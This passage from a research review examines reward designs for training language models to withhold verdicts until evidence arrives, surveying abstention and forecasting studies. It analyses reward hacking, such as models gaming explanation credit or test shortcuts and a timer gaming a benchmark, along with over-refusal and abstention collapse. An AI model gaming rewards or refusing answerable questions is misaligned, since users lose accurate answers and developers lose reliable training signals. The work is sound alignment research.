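Some rules that reward honest probabilities lack this second property. One is the logarithmic score, which subtracts the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If it replaced the Brier term, "arson, 60%" would earn about −0.07 on average. The model would do better to answer "comet, 0%", because an answer that is certainly wrong earns exactly 0 when given with 0% confidence. The Brier term can never exceed 1, so Damani and colleagues can prove that it doesn't reward choosing an answer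 that is certainly wrong.

For one of their training sets, they took questions that require facts from two paragraphs and removed neither, one or both paragraphs, in equal proportions. The model had to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, but it never received the missing paragraphs later.

With this reward, the best reply at hour two is "arson, 60%". That reply is honest and enough for some readers, but mentioning the pending laboratory report as well adds nothing to the reward.

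The value-estimate method of Davidov and colleagues, which stops a model partway through its reasoning, has a similar limit because it doesn't teach the model to describe the missing evidence. They train a small network to estimate the chance of success and leave the language model unchanged. To train the network, they take finished replies and label every earlier point in the text with whether the final answer proved correct. If the estimated chance of success is 60%, the rule stops the model when giving up earns 0.75 points but lets it continue when giving up earns 0.5.

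### What counts as correct on Monday?

None of these rewards depends on evidence that arrives later. Mohamadi and colleagues do treat "I don't know" as provisional, by asking the same model the same question again until it answers. This helps with logic puzzles, where a new attempt may find the solution, but asking again on Monday would only produce a verdict based on the same unnamed witness.

To account for time, developers must decide which reply counts as correct on each date. A hindsight label for the warehouse is "arson" on every date, because that was the final answer. A time-indexed label is "not yet settled" at hour two and on day two, and "arson" on day nine. The next table shows three models' scores on this fire. With hindsight labels, a correct verdict earns 1 point and "not yet" earns 0. With time-indexed labels, a reply that matches the label earns 1 point, a premature verdict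 loses 1, and a false suspension earns 0.

| Replies at hour two, day two and day nine | Hindsight labels | Time-indexed labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "yes", "yes" | 3 | −1 |
| "Not yet", "not yet", "yes" | 1 | 3 |
| "Not yet", "not yet", "not yet" | 0 | 2 |

On this fire, hindsight labels give a lucky guesser three times as many points as a careful model, but the labels work better over many fires. With a penalty of 3, each guess at 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, because 40 in 100 are wrong. The penalty discourages these guesses only if the training stories are a fair sample. If a developer built the dataset from arson trials, "yes" would be right every time, and no penalty would discourage the model from guessing it.

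Time-indexed labels don't reward lucky guesses, but someone has to judge whether the evidence available at the time was sufficient, and automated systems have been poor at this. According to the review in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a recent fact-checking contest, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The review also cites work by Joren and colleagues, who found that large models tend to answer when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient.

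A developer could train a separate model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) describes such a model for emerging stories. It was trained on ChatGPT's judgments, so it may repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. When this model rates the evidence as insufficient, the system searches again, up to a set limit. If the evidence is still insufficient, the system falls back on its own reasoning and gives a verdict instead of reporting that the question can't yet be settled.

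Prediction market prices can serve as training labels without a judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes training small models to match current prices on Polymarket. If traders put an outcome at 60%, the target is 60% regardless of what happens. Models of three sizes all stopped improving at about the same level, apparently because they relied on AI-written news summaries that were sometimes wrong. This method is also limited because traders make mistakes and most warehouse fires have no prediction market.

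The last row of the table shows another weakness of time-indexed labels. A model that always suspends judgment gets two of the three points without reading anything, much like the program that always answered "ambiguous" on LiveFact's earliest slice.

### Training on dated news

Developers have already trained models on news published before an event's outcome was known, mostly to make forecasts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used prediction-market questions with news headlines and rewarded forecasts according to what later happened (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*). Researchers have since extended this approach to much larger question sets and to models that search for their own evidence.

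Hindsight labels work well here because the model gives probabilities instead of verdicts. Suppose it makes a forecast for each of 100 fires like the one at the warehouse, and 60 prove to be arson. If it gives arson a 60% probability every time, its average Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If it gives 100% every time, it scores 0 on 60 fires and 1 on the other 40, for an average of 0.40. Luck on individual fires averages out, and nobody has to decide whether Monday's evidence was sufficient.

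In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles. They found that rewarding only correct answers hurt calibration, but a reward equivalent to that of Damani and colleagues discouraged models from exploring possible answers to hard questions. This is probably because an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns at most 0.05² = 0.0025 points on average, so the model gains almost nothing by looking for it. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a correct answer, which raises that maximum to 0.0525.

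In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model runs its own searches, limited to information published before a cutoff date. Training with a Brier reward improved calibration by 30–40% and reduced the average number of searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. The developers see the drop in searches as a sign of discipline. But it could be a drawback when a model needs to recognize that a question cannot yet be settled, because the model has to look for evidence, such as a laboratory report, before it can say that there isn't any.

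The training run closest to the warehouse case is in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model forecast the outcomes of 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasts. On each date, it could search only articles published by then. The grader scored every forecast against the final outcome, so the model could train on the same event with different amounts of evidence available.

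For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same events with only one date per event. Training on several dates lowered the error from 0.668 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Some of this gain may come from having almost four times as many training examples, but the gain was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when premature conclusions are most likely. It was 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days.

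Ye and colleagues also prove that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort the probabilities a model learns to forecast. In their tests, training with the division made the forecasts too extreme, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The AlphaBet model always gives probabilities and cannot reply "not yet". In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do reward a similar reply. They trained a model to check claims using only web pages published by the date of the claim, excluding fact-checking sites. "Not enough information" is one of four possible verdicts and earns full marks when correct. It was the right verdict for 556 of the 7,483 claims used in reinforcement learning, or about 7%.

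OpenFC also gives the model a bonus for efficient searching, but only if it uses the search tools more than three times, so it can't earn the bonus by giving up immediately. The bonus is at most 0.15 points, compared with 1 for the right verdict.

However, each claim in OpenFC has only one date. The model never sees the same claim again with the missing evidence added, so it can't learn when to switch from "not enough information" to an answer. The correct verdicts also come from existing datasets, so if the date filter removes the page that originally settled a claim, the model could lose points for correctly replying that it lacks the information.

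In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (Zeng, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a small program reads posts about a claim in the order they were posted and decides after each one whether to continue or stop. When it stops, a language model judges whether the claim is a rumour. Zeng and colleagues considered it too hard to write a reward for good timing, because the right moment depends on both the evidence and the language model's ability, so they trained the program on examples of good and bad stopping points.

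They chose those points in hindsight. Some examples stop at the first correct verdict, and others at the first correct verdict that never changes afterwards. In the warehouse case, if the language model would have answered "arson" at hour two and kept to it, both methods would mark hour two as the ideal moment to stop. Examples in which the language model ends up wrong partly offset this by teaching the program when not to stop. But "continue" is only an internal signal, so readers don't learn what the system is waiting for.

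None of these projects, and apparently no other published training run, trains a language model on successive parts of the same news story while counting "not yet" as a correct early reply. The designs below are therefore proposals that combine components researchers have tested separately.

### Scoring the whole story

The most promising proposal is to score a sequence of replies together. The model first sees the documents available on the first date. If it replies "not yet", it moves on to the next date and sees any documents that have arrived since. If it gives a verdict, the sequence ends. The grader then scores the verdict against what turned out to be true and subtracts a penalty for the delay.

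Suppose, as in the previous section, that the laboratory report will make one of the two answers 95% likely and that a model loses 0.2 points by waiting for it. The table compares the choices of a model that is currently 60% confident in one answer.

| Penalty for a wrong verdict | "Yes" now | Never answering, graded alone | "Not yet", then a verdict on day nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 |
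| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Waiting is best in every row, including the first, which uses ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues' result still holds for a reply graded on its own. But here the model can still earn points with another reply after saying "not yet", so it has a reason to wait even when wrong answers aren't penalized. This suggests that the biggest flaw in current rewards, at least for developing news, may be that the exercise ends after one reply.

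Grading also requires only hindsight labels, so nobody has to judge whether Monday's evidence was enough. A model that never answers loses 0.2 points for the delay. A lucky guess still earns a full point on one fire, but guessing scores worse than waiting over many fires.

Adding up separate scores for each date wouldn't have the same effect, because with hindsight labels the model that answered "yes" three times would again get three points. The sequence has to end at the first verdict, much as a reader may act on the first verdict they get and never ask again.

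The method makes training harder because the reward for Monday's "not yet" comes only on day nine, so the algorithm has to pass credit back to the earlier reply. Ye and colleagues ran into a related problem when they let their model keep notes from one date to the next. The version with notes did slightly worse than the one without. They suggest that this was because they rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

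### How much should waiting cost?

If the penalty for delay is too high, the model will guess. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes a system that reads a conversation step by step and decides when to raise an alarm. The penalty for a mistake is $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. The penalty for waiting until the last step is $1-\alpha$, added in equal parts at each step.

In the warehouse example, with day nine as the last step and $\alpha$ at 0.8, guessing now has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Waiting has a penalty of 0.2 for the delay plus 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the remaining risk of error, or 0.24 in total, so the model should wait. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.20 for guessing and 0.525 for waiting, so the model should guess. The two penalties are equal when $\alpha$ is about 0.74.

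If that system never raises an alarm, it counts as having answered "no". In the warehouse fire example, this rule would treat a suspended answer as a finding that the fire was an accident. A training run for news therefore has to keep "not yet" and "no" separate until the end.

Developers also need to choose when the delay penalty starts. If it starts with the fire, it covers a wait the model can't avoid, which is reasonable when readers need an answer soon. If it starts when the laboratory publishes its report, it covers only the model's delay in using the report. That is fairer to a careful model, but somebody must then identify the day the evidence became sufficient, which brings back the problem with time-indexed labels.

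### Before-and-after pairs

Full sequences need many dated documents and many replies per story. Asking each question just twice requires fewer of both. The first version includes the documents from just before the decisive evidence, and the second adds that evidence. The model should reply "not yet" to the first and give the answer to the second. If only a fully correct pair earns points, a model can't earn any by always guessing, which fails the first version, or by always suspending judgment, which fails the second.

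A model that never gets both halves of a pair right would then have nothing to learn from, so developers might give partial credit at first or fine-tune it on examples. They also have to prevent shortcuts. Later versions usually contain more documents, so a model could learn to answer whenever the input is long. Adding irrelevant articles to the early version would remove that clue. Some pairs should also include a laboratory report that settles nothing, so the model can't learn to answer whenever the word "laboratory" appears.

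Pairs also make it easier to set the penalty for false suspension. Suppose a correct reply earns 1 point, a false suspension costs $f$ points, and a share $s$ of the training questions has the label "not yet". A model that always suspends then earns $s - f(1-s)$ on average, which is zero or less only if

$$f \ge \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With pairs, $s$ is one half and a penalty of 1 is enough. If 84% of the labels were "not yet", as in LiveFact's earliest slice, the penalty would have to be at least 5.3. Such a heavy penalty could bring back premature conclusions, because it would strongly favor guessing when the model is unsure whether the evidence is sufficient. Mohamadi and colleagues leave penalties for needless abstention to future work.

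### Credit for naming the missing evidence

Rewards based on sequences and pairs teach a model when to withhold a conclusion, but they give the same credit to a bare "not yet" as to a reply that mentions the laboratory report. To train models to give the fuller reply, developers would have to reward the explanation as well.

With an archive of dated documents, a grader could check whether a reply written on Monday described the evidence that settled the question on day nine. That shouldn't be the only way to earn credit, because asking for footage from the loading dock would have been sensible on Monday even if the camera turned out to be broken. The grader could accept any item that wasn't yet available and would have settled the question, but a second language model would probably have to judge that, and it would make mistakes.

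A model that gets credit for naming the missing evidence could cheat by listing everything, such as laboratory reports, camera footage, phone records and a confession. A limit of one or two items would help, as would a small deduction for each item that could not have settled the question. The credit should also be small compared with the points for a correct verdict, like the search bonus in OpenFC, and the grader should give it only when withholding a verdict was right. Otherwise a model could earn it by writing a detailed request for a report that is already among its documents.

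## What has training achieved, and how does it go wrong?

Researchers have trained models to decline to answer far more unanswerable questions than before, and in some cases to name the missing information. But they have done this mostly with questions for which that information never becomes available.

### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

Suppose Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. We can't work out how many slices are left without knowing how many there were at the start. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models often mention in their reasoning that information like this is missing, then assume a number and answer anyway. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in 45.3% of the questions with missing information but abstained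 on only 18.6%.

Judge-Then-Solve has the model first list what the question provides, check whether that is enough, and write "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,091 example replies written by GPT-5.2, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for keeping to the format, acting on the stated judgment, and abstaining or answering correctly. The training questions were mostly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medicine.

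| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, prompt only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
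| Qwen3-30B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training with Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek and Qwen abstained almost every time they detected a gap. But Qwen detected no more gaps than it did when a prompt told it to check for them, and it still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate was less than 7 percentage points higher than with the prompt. The trained models also declined to answer 7.6% (DeepSeek) and 5.3% (Qwen) of the answerable questions, while the untrained models had declined none.

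*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward that encourages a model to stop reasoning once it detects that information is missing. The reward also shortened the reasoning of all four models tested.

Judging whether a question can be answered before working on it suits the pizza problem, because a reader can see that a number is missing without solving anything. It is riskier with a file of evidence. Detective Fletcher's file pointed to the gardener, but a reader had to work through it to see that. A model that must first decide whether the file is sufficient could easily suspend judgment when it shouldn't.

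### Naming what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to explain why it abstains. One of their examples asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. The model should reply "I don't know" and point out that $y$ is undefined.

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on about 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30% of which had no answer. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and an explanation earned another 0.7 if a second small model judged that it matched a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1 point.

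The table gives results on their test of about 2,900 questions, including versions with one part of the training removed.

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Wrongly said "I don't know" | Rightly said "I don't know" | Also named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
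| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reward for the explanation | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for wrong abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The fully trained model identified the gap more often than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which did so 46.5% of the time. Most of that skill came from imitating examples. Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to say "I don't know" but rarely to explain why, probably because it wrote too few good explanations for the reward to reinforce. Adding the reward for explanations to the rest of the training improved the result by about 5 points.

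This training can easily make a model abstain too often. When the penalty for wrong abstention was removed, the model correctly abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable questions. This was the best result in the table, so a developer who tested only unanswerable questions would have chosen this version. But the model also said "I don't know" to 36.2% of the answerable questions, up from 20.4%, and its accuracy on them fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

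Liang and colleagues conclude that the full training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the untrained model. But the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain left accuracy about 10 points lower than it could have been.

### Refusing to act on weak evidence

Deciding whether one unnamed witness is enough to call a fire arson takes judgment, and there is no deleted number to look for. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, came closer to testing this kind of judgment by checking whether a model recognises that evidence doesn't support a causal claim. For instance, an analysis might credit a course with raising sales when only the best salespeople took it. The test prompts told the model to act on such an analysis and did not invite it to check the reasoning.

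Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,063 prompts with suitable replies, then used reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. Among 40 outputs from each version, correct refusals rose from 25% before training to 100% afterwards. Before this training, the model was already right 75–85% of the time when the prompt asked it to evaluate the claim, so it could often detect the problem but didn't act on it unprompted.

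The trained model wrongly refused only 3 of 281 sound claims (1.1%), compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Yin also trained a control copy on the same material, with the replies shuffled so that they no longer matched the prompts. The control refused 91.1% of the sound claims and gave a correct refusal in only 5% of the tests on flawed ones. Even 60 steps of reinforcement learning with correct labels did not fix these problems.

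The automatic judge that supplied the training reward marked 56.2% of the control's replies correct, but only 5% were correct according to later ratings. Rewards from such a judge could teach a model to refuse without good reason.

Those later ratings came from two sessions with AI models that Yin didn't identify, and no human expert checked the results. The 40 outputs per version were repeated replies to prompts from only eight templates, and the training used the same kinds of task. Yin didn't show that the test prompts were absent from the training data, so the perfect score may partly reflect memorization. Fine-tuning alone also reached 100%, so any benefit from adding the reward could not appear in the score.

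### Waiting for a step to finish

In the experiment closest to real waiting, Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, trained an assistant that watches a cook through a head-mounted camera. Every five seconds, software asks it whether the current step is complete and, if not, whether the cook has made a mistake. The correct answer to the first question changes from "no" to "yes" when the step ends and the evidence appears.

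Chen first showed that a model could score well on existing tests without watching the video. A timer raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declared the step complete after 30. It scored 0.373 out of 1 for detecting mistakes on Ego-MC-Bench, while the best published result was 0.27. But it never confirmed a step at the right time and would be useless in a kitchen.

Chen matched training examples on elapsed time to make it a poor guide to whether a step had finished. For a step that had just ended, Chen looked for another step in the same recording that had been running equally long but had at least 20 seconds to go. In one pair from the test videos, both steps had been running for 20.5 seconds, but one had just finished and the other had 87 seconds left. A model that relies only on elapsed time has to give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong.

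The base model was Qwen3-VL-2B, which can process video, and the training set contained 209 cooking videos. Chen then tested the model on 931 matched pairs, measuring how often it gave the correct member of the pair the higher probability of "yes".

| Basis for the answer | Pairs about completion | Pairs about mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 50% | 50% |
| Typical duration of the step | 65% | 54% |
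| Untrained model | 66% | 59% |
| Trained without matched pairs | 87–92% | 63–67% |
| Trained with matched pairs | 90–92% | 75–77% |

Ordinary training on the videos was enough to teach the model what a finished step looks like. The matched pairs helped mainly with mistakes. In one comparison on steps without mistakes, they cut false alarms from 18.3% to 7.3% of checks. Examples taken at random moments of the same steps worked about as well, reaching 74% on the pairs about mistakes. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model many moments when time has passed but nothing has happened yet, so exact matching may not be necessary.

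Chen also replaced each test video with another recording, usually of the same recipe, but kept the instructions and timing. The model then confirmed 13.4% of steps on time, down from 41.2%. Late confirmations rose from 12% to 28%, and false alarms became less common. When the expected evidence didn't appear, the model mostly kept waiting.

The model was still poor at identifying what had gone wrong. In a manual check of 25 correctly timed alarms, it identified the actual mistake in 9, part of it in 3 and a different mistake in 13. It also never explains what it is waiting for.

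Similarly, if most news stories in the training data are settled by day nine, a model could learn to answer on day nine without reading the story. Developers could pair stories about two nine-day-old fires, only one of which has a laboratory report, so that the date no longer indicates whether the question is settled.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models on mathematics and programming problems split into parts, with one part revealed per turn. Some conversations included every part, and the model earned a point for a correct final answer. Others stopped early, and the model earned a point for replying "Abstain". The rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%, and the score for solving problems over several turns rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

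Training began with complete problems and added turns only as the model improved, because a model that almost never reaches a correct answer in a long conversation has little to learn from. Training on developing news stories would probably need a similar progression. But in these problems the user already knows the missing information, and the model can earn a point in each conversation for either abstaining or answering, never for doing one and then the other.

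### Eight replies that all abstain

Rewards that penalise wrong answers can teach a model to stop answering altogether. Under GRPO, a model learns only from differences between the rewards of its replies to the same question. If it writes eight replies and all of them abstain, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered correctly.

The more often a model abstains, the less likely training is to reverse the habit. If the model answers 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight replies contain an answer ($1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$). A fixed penalty for delay, like the 0.2 points in the earlier example, wouldn't help a model that never answers, because all eight replies would lose the same amount.

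Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model gets into this state. Developers often add a term to the training objective that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and they might expect it to prevent such a collapse. Let $v$ be an internal score that sets the probability of answering, $\sigma(v)$. For a single question, training changes $v$ in proportion to

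$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

Here $m$ is the average number of points from answering, $v_0$ is the score before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards it. The factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, which makes both the reward and the pull about 250 times weaker.

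If every question had its own $v$, the model would learn to abstain only on questions where answering loses points. In practice, questions share parameters, so losing many points on hard questions also makes the model less willing to answer easy ones. The collapse happens only if answering every training question loses points on average. Training on early news could easily meet this condition, since most claims in LiveFact's earliest slice were still unsettled.

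Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B using trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to reply. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

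A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps in its only run, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The collapse is easy to miss on the training curve because the average reward rises from negative towards zero as the model stops losing points, which looks like progress.

Replacing groups of replies that all received the same reward with fresh samples doesn't help either. Che and colleagues prove that this requires more samples without changing the expected effect of each sampled reply.

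GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. This also happens when only one response in the group answers and the rest abstain. With seven abstentions, the one answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 3 or 100.

They fix this by requiring the model to answer every question during training and state its confidence. They score both with essentially the reward that Chandak and colleagues used for forecasting. Abstention happens only after training, when software withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Che and colleagues show that a correct answer must earn more than 1 point on top of the score for accurate confidence. If it earned nothing extra, an unsure model could gain by giving a worse answer and accurately reporting low confidence in it.

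With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5B model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. A small component estimated the model's confidence from its internal state, so it is unclear how well the fix works when the model writes its confidence in words.

The repair also produces what Schuster called an attached system, which can report only that confidence was too low. To get a suspended answer, developers would still have to train the model to say what evidence is missing, and perhaps to give a probability in every reply.

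### Does the model judge the evidence or the wording?

A model trained to decline unknowable questions might instead learn a simpler rule, such as declining any question about the future. Aggarwal (2026) tested for this in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers.

The test contained 48 questions about the future whose answers the model could work out, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. It also contained 54 questions about the present with no available answer, such as whether a die that somebody has rolled and covered shows at least a 6. A model that had only learned to decline questions in the future tense would get nearly all of these wrong. The trained model declined none of the 48 answerable questions and all 54 unanswerable ones,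 and a second training run gave the same result.

The model may still have recognized the unknowable questions from words such as "fair", "hidden" and "covered", which appear often in them. The covered die also differs from a question that nobody can ever settle, because somebody could lift the cover. The most useful reply would be to suggest doing so, but the test records only whether the model declined.

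The trained behaviour depended heavily on the reply format. When the prompt left room for reasoning, the model from the main training run declined every unknowable sports question and answered the matching answerable ones. When the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, it declined unknowable sports questions only 4 percentage points more often than answerable ones. It often asked to search the web instead, though no search could reveal the result of a future match. Another copy, trained on slightly fewer cases, gave a probability for all 48 unknowable cryptocurrency and weather questions it saw in this format.

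Untrained models go wrong differently, by answering more often when they are given more data, even if the data is false. Aggarwal asked 12 leading models whether an asset's price would be higher on a later date, and let them answer, search or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time with no data and 54.0% of the time with a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a second experiment, they answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number was false.

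The average combines very different results from individual models. In the second experiment, four models never answered, although one of them mostly gave unreadable replies. Three others answered nearly every time. Most of the effect came from three Claude models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel, real or fabricated.

These figures count any probability as an answer, and many of the probabilities were close to 50%. A reply of "52%" to a question about next month's price is a reasonable forecast, not a premature conclusion. If only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% are counted, the rate with the full panel in the first experiment falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Still, the forecasts were slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250, so the panel encouraged the models to offer numbers that had no value.

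Telling the models to judge whether the question was knowable before acting reduced the answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. In Judge-Then-Solve, a prompt to check for missing information also had a large effect. For a developing story, this suggests that a detailed but unreliable page, such as a map of the fire with invented times and temperatures, could lead a chatbot to give a verdict when a bare rumour would not.

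### From missing premises to missing evidence

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) is a rare test of whether abstention training carries over to real investigations. Its models read files on aircraft accidents, ship accidents, vehicle defects and similar events. A model requests evidence over several turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. The correct decision comes from the official report, which often concludes that investigators could not determine the cause.

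In one case, a small plane hit trees after failing to climb. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. A model that Bi and colleagues had fine-tuned left the cause open and named the missing records. A 9B model without that training concluded that the engine had failed and treated the case as settled.

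Of the 64 test cases, models should close 23 and leave 41 open. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a model that leaves every case open scores 50%.

| Model | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 10.1% | 68.3% | 39.2% |
| Abstain-R1, based on Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 47.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9% |
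| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on investigations | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 58.5% | 79.3% |

Abstain-R1 did worse than the model it was built from. This is weak evidence that its judgment is worse, because any reply without a clear "closed" or "not closed" counted as wrong, and a score so far below 50% suggests many such replies. A 3B model trained on single questions may have struggled with a long investigation. At the least, learning to spot an undefined $y$ didn't prepare it for this task.

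A model could score well just by learning where cases come from, because most of the aviation and vehicle cases stay open, while most cases from transport and chemical-safety boards close. A rule that uses only the source scores 83.0%, almost the same as the best model. Within each source, where that rule scores exactly 50%, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.1%, so it had learned more than where cases came from. However, Bi and colleagues chose this version of the model partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases, which may inflate its score a little.

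The paper's most informative test uses cases that should close, and compares removing the evidence behind the conclusion with removing the same number of other items. Removing the crucial evidence lowered the fine-tuned model's rate of closing by 26 percentage points more than removing other items did. The difference was 6 points for the untrained model and 7 for Gemini. Gemini usually found the right cause, but its decision to close depended little on whether the supporting evidence was present.

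Reinforcement learning then made the decisions more accurate but somewhat less dependent on the evidence. The reward depended only on whether the decision was right, and a model can sometimes decide correctly by recognising the kind of case. When Bi and colleagues instead rewarded the quality of the conclusion, scored by another model, training collapsed and the model never closed a case.

A file with and without its crucial evidence closely resembles the before-and-after pairs proposed in the previous section, but Bi and colleagues used such files only for testing. Deleted-premise training could be a first stage before training on such pairs, since it teaches a model to act on a gap it has noticed and to describe it. It can't teach a model to look for a report that may have appeared since yesterday, or to recognise that a new report doesn't settle the question.

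Xu and colleagues found that leading models often answered "ambiguous", or refused on safety grounds, even when the evidence in LiveFact showed that a claim was false. In one example, the names of political leaders and a conflict zone appeared to trigger the refusal. Training models further to abstain could make this worse unless the training also penalises them for holding back once the evidence settles the question.

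## Do models revise their answers when the evidence arrives?

In the earlier waiting example, replying "not yet" on Monday was useful only if the model gave a verdict after the laboratory report. Developers therefore need to know whether models change their answers when they should.

### What a test of revision needs

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two conditions. A model should keep its answer when a user insists on a different one but the evidence is the same, and it should change its answer when the evidence changes. A tester has to check both, because a model that never changes its answer meets the first condition and fails the second. Showing a model a new document and seeing whether its reply changes tests only the second.

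A tester also needs a standard for how far an answer should move. Suppose a model puts the chance of arson at 60% and then reads about a finding that is three times as probable under arson as under an accident. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, so the model should move to about 82%. With real news, nobody knows that ratio, so the tester needs another standard, such as the average of many human forecasts.

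As in other tests with time-sliced evidence, the documents need reliable dates after the model's training cutoff. Some documents, like the police statement on day two, should give the model no reason to change its answer. In some turns, the user should object without offering evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) makes the model's first answer, the user's answer and the document's answer all different, so a tester can see which one the model followed.

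Researchers have mostly tested these things one or two at a time. LiveFact, for example, has dated evidence but no objections from users.

### Forecasts before and after a headline

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people can revise their estimates until shortly before the answer is known. They kept yes-or-no questions with at least 100 human forecasts. To identify when news had arrived, they looked for new comments under a question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and chose the article closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-news pairs.

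Each model made two forecasts per pair. The first prompt contained the question and its posting date. The second contained a later date and the news item's title and headline. Yuan and colleagues then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the combined human forecast over the same period.

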